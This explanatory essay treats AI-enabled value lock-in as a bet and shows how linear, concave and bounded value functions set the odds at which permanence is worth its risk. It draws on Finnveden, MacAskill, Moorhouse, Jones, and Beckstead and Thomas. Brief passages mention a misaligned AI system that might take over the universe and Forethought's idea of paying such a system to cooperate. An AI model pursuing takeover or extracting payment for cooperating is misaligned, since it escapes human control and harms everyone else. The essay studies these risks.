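# AI-enabled value lock-in as a bet: how the curvature of value decides when permanence is worth its risk

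## What value lock-in is and what the bet consists of

Value lock-in is an event after which the values that steer a civilisation are very unlikely to change for a very long time. These are the values that guide those in power, such as a religion, a theory of justice or a view about which beings count morally. Regimes that sought permanence have so far failed because leaders died, successors thought differently and rivals invaded. Researchers who study the long-term future now take lock-in seriously because advanced AI could remove several of these obstacles at once.

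Whoever brings about a lock-in makes a bet. If the values are close to the best available, a very long and very good future may follow, but if they are badly mistaken, the mistake lasts just as long and nobody can undo it. The alternative is an open future, in which no set of values is permanent and later people or systems can still change course. Whether the bet is worth taking depends on the odds and on how much better a superb future is than a merely decent one under a given moral view. According to a common claim, views on which value grows in proportion to the good produced count in favour of lock-in, and views on which it levels off count against it.

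The discussion of value lock-in is about twenty years old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied some early vocabulary in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which described world orders with one decision-maker at the top and suggested that such an order might be perpetually stable. The philosopher Toby Ord then tied lock-in to existential catastrophe, writing in *The Precipice* (2020) that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". William MacAskill gave value lock-in a chapter of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and the economist Robin Hanson replied within the year. The fullest treatment is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which first appeared on an online forum in October 2022. The research organisation Forethought later published MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), about how to improve the futures in which we survive,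 as distinct from how to survive.

### Defining lock-in by probability

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of possibilities keeps any real probability afterwards. Values are locked in if many different values could have ended up guiding powerful actors before the event, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The definition also includes lock-in that isn't permanent, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. For instance, it could end after a billion years when Earth's civilisation meets an alien one.

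The probabilities are the ones an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather or the genes of unborn people as random. They are not the probabilities that people living at the time would assign, since those people may not know that anything has been settled.

Ord instead defines lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues quote him, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry similarly refers to values that "can no longer be altered". Both wordings leave unclear for whom change is impossible. An AI system built to reject a certain reform may have the power to carry it out but will never do so. MacAskill makes the same point about human rulers in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays. Rulers who keep shaping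 society one way indefinitely could change their minds but won't. He regards these as some of the central cases, and a definition based on what is possible excludes them.

The probabilistic definition has drawbacks too. It draws no sharp line, since "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reduction are matters of degree, and MacAskill accepts that lock-in in this sense is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. It also covers both good and bad futures, whereas Ord's remark about potential applies only to bad ones. Under this definition, human extinction counts as a lock-in event, and the moment when either the United States or China becomes the world's hegemon might also count, even if the winner's form of government later changes beyond recognition.

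Finnveden and colleagues also concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. Both reduce uncertainty about future values. The difference matters for the bet because the reflective society has presumably had a better chance to find its errors and can still correct any it missed.

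Lock-in can also happen without anyone choosing it. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complained that MacAskill's use of the term mixes two processes. A power with stable values might take over the world and prevent deviations, or decentralised competition in a stable environment might make the fittest values the most common. Only a takeover, or a deliberate agreement with the same effect, is a bet that somebody places. Lock-in through competition is one of the things that could happen if nobody places that bet.

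### Values, institutions and procedures

Permanent values are different from permanent institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe AI-enforced agreements that could persist indefinitely "even if both parties came to regret them". The institution would then remain after the parties' values had changed. Values can also outlast an institution, as when a regime falls and its successor pursues the same ends. MacAskill holds that the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime, and he counts as values those that include a method for revising them.

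Lock-in can cover procedures as well as ends. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could preserve goals such as reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, or a rule that future decisions be made democratically. The first fixes an end, the second rules out one class of acts, and the third fixes only how people decide. An institution can in this way resist all change except from a few sources its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The proposal for a long reflection, a protected period for working out what to value before anyone acts irreversibly, depends on this partial stability.

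### Singletons, AGI and the vehicles of lock-in

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent internal and external threats to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code adopted everywhere. It may contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own goals.

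A singleton makes lock-in easier but can exist without it. Voters in a world republic, for example, might change its aims every generation. Conversely, several powers could each fix their own values and hold their territory indefinitely if defence required far fewer resources than attack. Finnveden and colleagues use a narrower concept, a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs.

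Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues do not assume superintelligence, and they think AI well below the human level in some areas might be enough. They also do not claim that stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since the right kinds of system could take longer to develop.

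AGI could carry values forward in two main ways. One is through an institution that AI runs. MacAskill imagines a hegemon that trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, gives it the means to do so, and stores copies of the original AGI. When later systems disagree about what the constitution requires, officials reload the original AGI and consult it, much as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution.

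The other way AI could lock in values is through the design of successors. MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. This could entrench values with very little coercion, because a regime would not need secret police if its population had been designed to support it sincerely. It could also happen without a dictator, if each generation designed its successors to share the prevailing morality.

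### The parts of the bet

To state the bet one needs a way to measure outcomes. The achievement level, written x, is the good that a future produces, counted linearly, as a share of what the best feasible future produces. "Best feasible" comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), in which Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill define it as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. So x is 1 for a best feasible future and 0 for extinction, and it falls below 0 if a future contains more bad than good. The bet then has five parts:

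- the chance that the chosen values are near-optimal, so that a civilisation faithful to them would come close to x = 1
- the outcome if they are near-optimal
- the outcome if they are mistaken
- the outcome of the open future that the lock-in replaces
- irreversibility

MacAskill argues that people should act as though they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that to commit today to a particular vision "would be a great mistake". Some errors would be hard for the people making them to notice. If future generations wrongly gave less weight to later lives than to earlier ones, the outcome they considered best could be only a small fraction as good as the best outcome by the correct standard, and they might still be content with it.

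A mistaken lock-in can therefore range from mild to severe. The worst case is what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, a world with civilisation intact and little or no value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of a much milder error. In it, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, reducing the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If a surviving free world has a value of 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Because the 5% loss is permanent, it outweighs the benefit of removing the extinction risk, even though the result is far from a dystopia.

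The value of leaving the future open is also uncertain. People might use their freedom to find better values, waste it, or lose it to someone else's lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability that the society has not yet entered a stable state is about 37% after a thousand years and less than one in twenty thousand after ten thousand years. Anyone who declines to lock in good values now therefore has to consider whose values might become permanent later.

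A society that keeps its future open can usually lock in values later, unless it loses the opportunity, but it cannot undo lock-in. Because the choice is irreversible, the society also cannot rely on wins and losses averaging out over many rounds. Bostrom observes that in a divided world, a state that stagnates may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform. None of this would help under a bad singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket".

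### Linear, concave and bounded value

A choice between lock-in and an open future is a choice between gambles. Comparing them requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking from best to worst does not show. A value function, written v(x), represents these differences by giving each outcome a number. The better gamble is the one with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers.

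The numbers come from how a moral view compares gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider moral views that can compare any two gambles and do so consistently, as defined by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They assign extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.7 if, on the view in question, it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of a best feasible future and a 30% chance of extinction. The shape of the function therefore represents the view's attitude to gambles.

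Someone might, for example, have to choose between a sure $50 and a coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. If each dollar adds the same value, the value function is linear and the two options are equally good. If each further dollar adds less than the one before, the function is concave and the sure $50 is better. If value is the square root of the money, for instance, the toss has an expected value of half of 10, or 5, which is the same as the value of a sure $25. A bounded function has an upper limit that value cannot exceed, however large the sum of money.

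Concave and bounded functions lead to similar choices in a coin toss but different ones at long odds. Suppose the gamble is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize, against the same sure $50. Under a linear function, the gamble is better once the prize exceeds $50,000, and under the square root, once it exceeds $50 million. Under a bounded function such as m/(m + 50), where m is the sum in dollars, no prize is large enough. The function approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the gamble is always worth less than 0.001, while the sure $50 is worth 0.5.

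For futures, x replaces dollars. Since x cannot go much above 1, only the curve's shape between 0 and 1 matters. If a view's upper limit lies far beyond anything civilisation could produce, the curve may be almost straight over that range. If civilisation could come near the limit with the resources of one solar system, the curve is nearly flat over most of the range.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The first is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a happy, free and peaceful society confined to our solar system. The second is a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the feasible value, assuming that nobody put the other galaxies to very good use. If value is linear in resources, the gamble has more than a hundred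 thousand times the expected value of the utopia. If value is bounded with a low limit, the utopia already has a large part of all possible value, and the gamble would almost certainly lose it.

This framework, expected utility theory, is the prevailing account of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it faces challenges from unbounded value and risk aversion, among others. Someone might think that every unit of good counts the same and still refuse the 0.001% chance out of caution. A standard value function can represent that refusal only as curvature, as though the extra good were worth less.

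An open future is itself a gamble, and locking in modest, decent values could be safer. The definitions alone don't settle which option is riskier. The utopia example can also make lock-in look like the long shot and the open future look safe, which is why the common claim about linear and concave views is appealing.

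## How the shape of the value function sets the odds at which lock-in pays

In the simplest version of the bet, a society decides once, today, whether to lock in a set of values or keep its future open, and nobody learns anything more before the outcome. Waiting and learning change the bet a good deal, but leaving them out makes the effect of curvature easy to see.

Lock-in leads to a high achievement level, xH, if the chosen values are near-optimal and a low one, xL, if they are mistaken. The open future leads to a level in between, x0, which we assume for now is certain. The levels in the worked cases below are made up for illustration.

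### The break-even formula

Let p be the chance that the chosen values are near-optimal. Lock-in then has an expected value of p × v(xH) + (1 − p) × v(xL), and the open future has a value of v(x0). Setting these equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (v(x0) − v(xL)) / (v(xH) − v(xL))

The numerator is the loss from a mistaken lock-in, compared with the open future, and the denominator is that loss plus the gain from a successful lock-in. If a mistake would lose three times as much value as a success would gain, the chance of success must be above 75% for lock-in to be worth the risk. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, leaves p* unchanged, so setting extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1 doesn't affect the threshold.

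If a mistake means extinction and success means a best feasible future, the formula simplifies to p* = v(x0), so the value function gives the break-even probability for each x0. Suppose someone thinks that most wonderful-seeming futures have less than half the value of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that this person should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of one of those wonderful-seeming futures. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, though they end up thinking that most achievable value does lie in a narrow range of futures.

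### Why a concave view needs better odds

Under a linear view, v(x) = x, so the break-even probability is t = (x0 − xL) / (xH − xL). The open future, x0, lies a fraction t of the way from xL to xH, so x0 = t × xH + (1 − t) × xL.

A chord is a straight line joining two points on a curve, here the points on the graph of v at xL and xH. At x0, the chord's height is t × v(xH) + (1 − t) × v(xL). A strictly concave curve lies above its chord everywhere between the two ends, so v(x0) is greater than that height. Subtracting v(xL) from both sides and dividing by v(xH) − v(xL), which is positive because more good is better, gives p* > t. The break-even probability is therefore higher under any strictly concave view than under the linear one, whatever the three levels are. For a convex function, which gets steeper as x rises, the curve lies below the chord, so p* < t.

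When the value function is concave, a successful lock-in adds good where the curve is relatively flat, while a mistaken one removes good where it is steep. The same geometry appears in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which examines what payment would persuade a misaligned AI system to cooperate if it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe. The payment must exceed half the universe if the system's utility is linear in resources, but it can be much smaller if the utility is concave.

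Two concave views can differ in how much they bend, and where. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) provides the standard tools for measuring this, and relates a measure of aversion to small risks to the premium a person would pay to avoid a given risk. On that measure, the function 1 − exp(−20x) has a curvature of 20 everywhere. The square root has a curvature of 1/(2x), which is higher than 20 when x is below 0.025 and lower after that. The square root is therefore more risk-averse among very poor futures, but not among better ones.

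### How the odds depend on the mistake

Suppose that near-optimal lock-in gives 0.9, mistaken lock-in gives 0.01 and the open future gives 0.2. Under the linear view, a mistake loses 0.19 and a success gains 0.70, so lock-in has the higher expected value if the chance of success is above 21%. Under the square-root view, a mistake loses 0.35 and a success gains 0.50, so the threshold rises to 41%.

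The function 1 − exp(−20x) represents a bounded view with a low limit. It reaches 0.98 at x = 0.2, and the remaining four-fifths of the range adds almost nothing. A mistake now loses 0.80 and a success gains 0.018, so the threshold probability of success is 98%.

Changing only the mistaken outcome gives the following break-even probabilities. The open future stays at 0.2 and near-optimal lock-in at 0.9.

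| Outcome of a mistaken lock-in | v = x | v = √x | v = 1 − exp(−20x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, a dystopia | 30% | undefined | 99.8% |
| 0.01, close to worthless | 21% | 41% | 98% |
| 0.15, a mistaken but decent ideology | 7% | 11% | 63% |

In the last column, p* is almost exactly 1 − exp(−20 × (x0 − xL)), because 0.9 is so far along the flat part of the curve. The threshold therefore depends on how far the mistake falls below the open future and hardly at all on the size of the prize. With the mistake at 0.01, cutting the prize from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves the exponential view's threshold at 98% but raises the linear view's from 21% to 39%.

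A threshold of 63% is still high, but little is at stake. If the mistaken ideology would produce 0.15, the best and worst outcomes of the bet differ by only 0.05 under the exponential view, on a scale where extinction and the best feasible future differ by 1. For someone who holds this view and has to live with a lock-in that has a 30% chance of success, the expected loss compared with the open future is 0.02 if the mistake is a decent ideology, 0.55 if it is close to worthless and 5.2 if it is a dystopia. Under the linear view, the same 30% chance makes lock-in better than the open future in the two milder cases and exactly as good in the dystopian one.

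On a concave view, how heavily lock-in is penalized depends on how bad the mistake would be in absolute terms. Someone who holds such a view has an overwhelming reason to oppose a gamble on values that might produce nothing of value, or worse than nothing, but only a slight reason to oppose a gamble between two decent ideologies.

The dystopian case also depends on how the function behaves below zero. The exponential function keeps getting steeper there, so that x = −0.1 has a value of −6.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill supply illustrative numbers that show how much this matters. They describe a cautious option, with a 90% chance of their common-sense utopia and 5% each for eutopia and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. Elsewhere they give sample values for common-sense utopia and the worst feasible future under three kinds of view.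 If eutopia counts as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the expected values are as follows:

- With no bound in either direction, the ambitious option has a value of 0.60 and the cautious one 0.05.
- With bounds above and below, the ambitious option still has 0.60, but the cautious one has 0.77.
- With a bound above and none below, the ambitious option falls to about −999, against 0.77.

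Putting an upper limit on value turns the ambitious option from a clear win into a moderate loss. Removing the lower limit makes it a disaster, even though the chance of dystopia is only one in ten.

### The same arithmetic in economics

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses calibrated numbers to analyze a choice that has the same form as the lock-in bet, though his subject is growth and extinction rather than the permanence of values. A society can adopt an AI technology that raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Jones asks how large that risk can be before adoption is a mistake. Because extinction has a value of zero in his model, the largest acceptable risk is one minus the break-even probability.

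Jones uses utility functions whose curvature is set by one number, γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and when γ is greater than 1, utility has an upper limit. The largest acceptable extinction risk falls from 35% when γ is 1.01 to 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3, so p*, the required chance of survival, rises from 65% to 95% and then 98%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that the expected gains from a technological cornucopia are much more likely to outweigh the loss from extinction when its curvature parameter is 1 or less.

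Jones then raises the prize to an immediate singularity with infinite consumption. The acceptable risk rises to 93% when γ is 1.01, but only to 7.1% and 2.6% at the two higher values. When γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking, a result he finds unappealing. This matches the exponential case above, where a larger prize makes almost no difference once the curve is flat.

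Jones finds that if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with fast growth rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. This is because the curvature reduces the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life, which he describes as "in the same units" as the extinction risk. The same distinction matters for lock-in. A moral view can be steeply concave in each person's wealth but linear in the number of lives, so its break-even probability depends on whether the best futures contain richer people or more of them.

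### When lock-in is the safe option

The thresholds so far assume that the open future is certain, and they can depend heavily on that assumption. If the open future is itself a gamble, the expected value of v across its outcomes replaces v(x0) in the formula. Suppose it has an even chance of 0.39 or 0.01 instead of a sure 0.2. The average is still 0.2, so under the linear view lock-in with outcomes of 0.9 and 0.01 still needs a 21% chance of success. But the threshold falls from 41% to 31% under the square root, and from 98% to 50% under the exponential function.

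When the possible outcomes of the open future vary enough, the recommendations of the two views switch. Suppose lock-in secures 0.15 for certain, perhaps through a constitution that guarantees a pleasant but limited society, while the open future has a 20% chance of 0.9 and an 80% chance of 0.001. Under the linear view, staying open is better, with an expected value of 0.18 against 0.15 for lock-in. Under the exponential view, lock-in is better, with a value of 0.95 against an expected 0.22 for the open future. Lock-in is also better under the square root, by 0.39 to 0.22.

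The gap is wide enough that someone with the exponential view should accept a far worse guarantee. In this example, a lock-in that secured just 1.2% of the best feasible good would match the open future. Under the exponential view, the open future would need more than a 95% chance of reaching 0.9 to be better than a guarantee of 0.15. Under the linear view, it would need more than a 17% chance. The chord argument still holds, but it now counts against staying open, because the open future is now the gamble and lock-in is the guaranteed outcome.

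A similar split can arise with the strong world government from *Beyond Existential Risk*, which removes a 1% extinction risk but causes a permanent 5% loss of value. Suppose instead that the 5% is a loss of achievement, from 0.9 to 0.855. Under the linear view the government is still worse, with an expected value of 0.855 against 0.891 without it. But under the more cautious exponential view, permanent authoritarian control is worth accepting to remove the extinction risk, by 1.00 to 0.99, because both levels of achievement are so close to the limit that the loss is negligible.

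Curvature describes an attitude to spread in outcomes. Someone with a concave view will accept a lower average in return for less spread, whether lock-in or an open future offers it. The common claim that linear views favour lock-in and concave views oppose it therefore depends on an empirical premise, that an open future has less spread in its outcomes. This premise is sound if people left free to choose will probably reach a decent outcome. But if they are likely to destroy themselves or squander nearly everything, a concave view may favour modest lock-in.

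### How much caution is reasonable

The exponential function makes the pattern easy to see, but few people would accept all its implications as a moral view. Forethought uses a function of the same form as a training target for AI systems. In its example, a system values wealth w, in dollars, at 1 − exp(−0.01w), so it chooses a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe. Forethought grants that this might seem "a little silly", but it does no harm in a system built to be easily bought off. If futures are valued at 1 − exp(−20x), a 51% chance of a future with a fifth as much good as a best feasible one (x = 0.2) is better than a 50% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise in either case.

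*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that standard decision theory doesn't rule this out, because its axioms allow a person's utility to be arbitrarily concave or convex in lives saved. Some decision theorists reply that the right degree of curvature is a question for ethics. *Exceeding Expectations* answers that a complete theory has to settle it somewhere, and that when only lives matter and all count equally, the theory should favour a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people over a 51% chance of saving ten.

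Less curvature also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by another 0.1%. Each swap looks like a clear improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must either recommend such long shots, reject some enormous gain because of a tiny added risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. If options are ranked by expected value, a theory with no upper limit on value recommends the long shots, and one with an upper limit rejects the enormous gain. Both sides of the argument over lock-in therefore have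 an awkward implication to defend.

Risk-sensitive decision theories allow for caution even when value is linear, by giving extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* applies one to longtermism, assuming that a world's goodness is its total human happiness. Such a theory might replace each probability of doing better than the worst outcome with its square. If lock-in leads to either 0.9 or 0.01 and the open future is a sure 0.2, this raises the break-even probability for a person with linear values from 21% to 46%. In the reversed example, where the open future is the gamble, its weighted value drops from 0.18 to 0.04, which makes lock-in at 0.15 the better choice. Like curvature, this kind of caution counts against whichever option has the wider spread of outcomes, so it doesn't generally favor openness either.

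### When curvature drops out

The shape of the value function makes no difference when every outcome is either near-best, with value v(xH), or near-worthless, with value v(xL). An option with probability q of the near-best outcome has an expected value of v(xL) + q × (v(xH) − v(xL)), which rises with q because v(xH) is greater than v(xL). If the open future has a 30% chance of being near-best, lock-in has the higher expected value whenever its own chance is above 30%, whether the value function is linear, square-root or exponential.

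*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this picture of the future Dichotomy. In its precise form, possible futures fall into two tight clusters of value, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do can move a future outside them. The essay examines Dichotomy because it would support Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. To test that rule, it splits an action's effect into the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the change in how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. For the world government, with a surviving free world valued at 100, the first part is +1 and the second is −5. Under Dichotomy, the second part would always be close to zero.

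*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three arguments for Dichotomy and finds all three unconvincing. The first is that any civilisation above some threshold of decency will be drawn towards the best form of society. One reason to expect this is that people tire of spending on themselves, so the very rich might put nearly all their extra wealth into moral ends. But they might choose the wrong ends, such as spending a galaxy's resources on temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator could also learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.

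Another argument is based on a low upper limit on value. If a happy society in one solar system comes close to the limit, almost every future that avoids disaster might count as near-best. But the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, yet high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. *Beyond Existential Risk* also objects that badness seems to have no matching limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even if a utopia ten times as large is only slightly better. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, the worst future could then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Bad futures would vary enormously in value instead of clustering, and even a tiny chance of the worst would give human survival a negative expected value.

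The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be far better than nearly all other likely uses, perhaps by a factor of more than a thousand. A civilisation would then produce an enormous amount of value if it found that use and very little if it didn't. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the most intense experiences may far exceed the rest. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus. In informal polls, most people said they would refuse a gamble with an even chance of death and an even chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic on the matter, which seems right because human experience is a poor guide to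 minds that nobody has yet designed.

Its main objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide the resources of space between them. If one group uses its share superbly and the others waste theirs, the total value could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything possible, depending on the shares. The objection is strong because it holds even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. It also means that curvature matters again. If the superb group controls 30% of the resources and the others produce neither good nor bad, x is about 0.3, and the future's value is about 0.3 under the linear function but above 0.99 under the exponential one. If the other groups produce suffering, however, the future could be terrible under a view with no lower limit on badness.

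Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with a more even one puts some probability in the middle. This argument fails if the best futures would be far better in a world where Dichotomy holds, since that possibility would dominate the average. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that some ways of comparing value across moral theories have this result. It objects that the same reasoning would give still more weight to ever more extreme theories, until the expected value of the best use of resources became undefined.

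A looser claim might be enough for practical purposes. Perhaps most lock-ins that miss the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. Someone comparing two options by their chance of a near-best outcome would then usually choose correctly, even though a few futures, such as an evenly divided cosmos, would have intermediate value. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a stricter thesis, and its objections don't rule out this looser one.

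Even if Dichotomy held, people could disagree about which futures belong in which cluster. Dichotomy concerns value, and different value functions can give the same achievement level very different values. Under the linear view, a future at x = 0.01 is nearly worthless, but under the exponential function it has a value of 0.18, and a future at 0.2 counts as near-best. Two people could therefore agree to choose whichever option has the greater chance of success and still choose differently, because one counts a pleasant society in a single solar system as a success and the other counts it as a failure. Curvature makes no difference to the choice only when the achievement levels lie close to the two extremes.

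## Which moral views are linear and which are concave in practice

Many people's moral views seem concave over the range of futures that civilisation could produce, because a happy society confined to one solar system already seems close to ideal to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this impression is usually misleading, and that most plausible views either are nearly linear in practice or imply that a very good future is hard to reach for some other reason.

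They call a view fussy if few futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and easygoing if many do. To test a view, they consider how the future might go if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes because those outcomes are best. The view is fussy if mostly-great futures, those with at least half the value of the best feasible one, are very unlikely under those conditions (say, a probability below 1%).

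### Views with no upper limit

If value has no upper limit, it could grow in proportion to resources, faster, or more slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill quickly dismiss the idea that it grows faster, since someone who believed this might accept a high chance of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside unbounded views on which value grows more slowly than resources, because these have nearly all the problems of bounded views as well as those of linear ones.

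This second group deserves more attention for the lock-in bet, because an unbounded function can still be very concave over the feasible range. Suppose value is the logarithm of one plus the number of star systems that a society uses ideally, and about 10^22 systems are within reach. A society that used 10^11 of them, roughly a galaxy's worth, would have half the value of one that used them all. If value is instead the square root of the number of systems, a society would need a quarter of them to reach half the value.

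On a linear view, each region of space and time contributes separately to the total value. Some arrangement of matter and energy therefore produces the most good per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet with a very long history or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A future is mostly great only if civilisation controls most of the reachable resources and puts them to almost exactly the right use.

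The requirement about use is demanding only if the best use is much better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is, because value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with wealth or city size. They add that anyone unsure about this should still expect a fat tail, because averaging a fat-tailed distribution with a thin-tailed one produces a fat-tailed one.

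This doesn't by itself make good outcomes rare. Someone might think the fat-tailed case and one where most well-meant uses are nearly as good as the best are equally likely. The chance of a mostly-great future could then be close to 50% once civilisation had spread, unless the best uses would be far better in absolute terms in the fat-tailed case.

### Why people put a limit on value

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live at any one time, Earth's environment has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Under a linear view, a guarantee of this utopia is worth far less than the 0.001% chance of a best feasible future discussed earlier.

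This is uncomfortable even without extreme odds. Under a linear view, a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction is also better than the original utopia.

Philosophers call this attitude to long shots fanaticism, or Pascalian fanaticism, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas prefer the word recklessness, and they find that it has worse consequences when infinite value is possible. They imagine descendants who must divide their resources between building a finite utopia and researching how to produce infinite value, which they are almost certain nobody can ever do. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research, however often it failed, unless they became completely certain that it was hopeless.

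Recklessness also causes trouble when every payoff is finite. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so by that measure it is better than every outcome it could produce. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore trade any winnings for a fresh gamble. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, whether or not the theory uses expected value.

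Someone with a linear view of value could still refuse these gambles by also accepting a moral rule against fanatical ones. But they would still have to say that the 0.001% chance is better than the utopia. Many people object to that judgement itself, and an upper limit on value avoids it.

### Limits on the value of the whole universe

The most natural bounded view puts the limit on the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a view is close to linear in practice. The universe is probably vast compared with the part we can observe, and it probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity can then change the total value only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth curve is almost a straight line.

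Suppose the value of the universe is T/(T + 0.05), where T is all the good in it, measured in best feasible human futures. If humanity is alone, a future at an achievement level of 0.2 has 84% of the value of a best feasible one, so value is strongly concave in what humanity achieves. If other civilisations already produce as much good as 1,000 best feasible human futures, the same future adds 20% of what a best feasible one would add, as it would under a linear view.

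*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that, for several important classes of moral view, each view converges with a counterpart that adds up value as the population unaffected by our choices grows towards infinity. The exponential function from the earlier worked cases is bounded but does not become linear in this way. Its curvature is the same everywhere, so adding a background of distant good rescales the curve without straightening it.

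Uncertainty about the background is a bigger problem. Suppose someone uses the function T/(T + 0.05) and thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity is alone and a 99% chance that others produce 1,000 units. The best feasible human future would add 0.95 to the value of the universe if we are alone, but only about 0.00000005 if we are not. After weighting by probability, the first possibility still counts about 190,000 times as much as the second, so this person should choose almost as if humanity were certain to be alone, and will therefore be strongly averse to risk. The chance of being alone would have to fall to about one in 20 million for the two possibilities to count equally.

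Beckstead and Thomas describe the same pattern in an imaginary utopia. Its historians believe that the past was wonderful but can't rule out a conspiracy theory that it was horrible. If total value has an upper limit, an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone if it is false, because a wonderful past leaves so little room for total value to rise. A limit on the value of the whole universe therefore leads to nearly linear choices only if the limit is far beyond what humanity could produce or we can be extremely confident that a great deal of good exists elsewhere.

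### Limits on the difference humanity makes

A bounded view can instead put the limit on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, only what happens inside the bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. If the limit is low enough, the view is concave over the feasible range.

Whether a bounded view is also easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the bounded function to the result. Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and the bads separately, then adds the two values.

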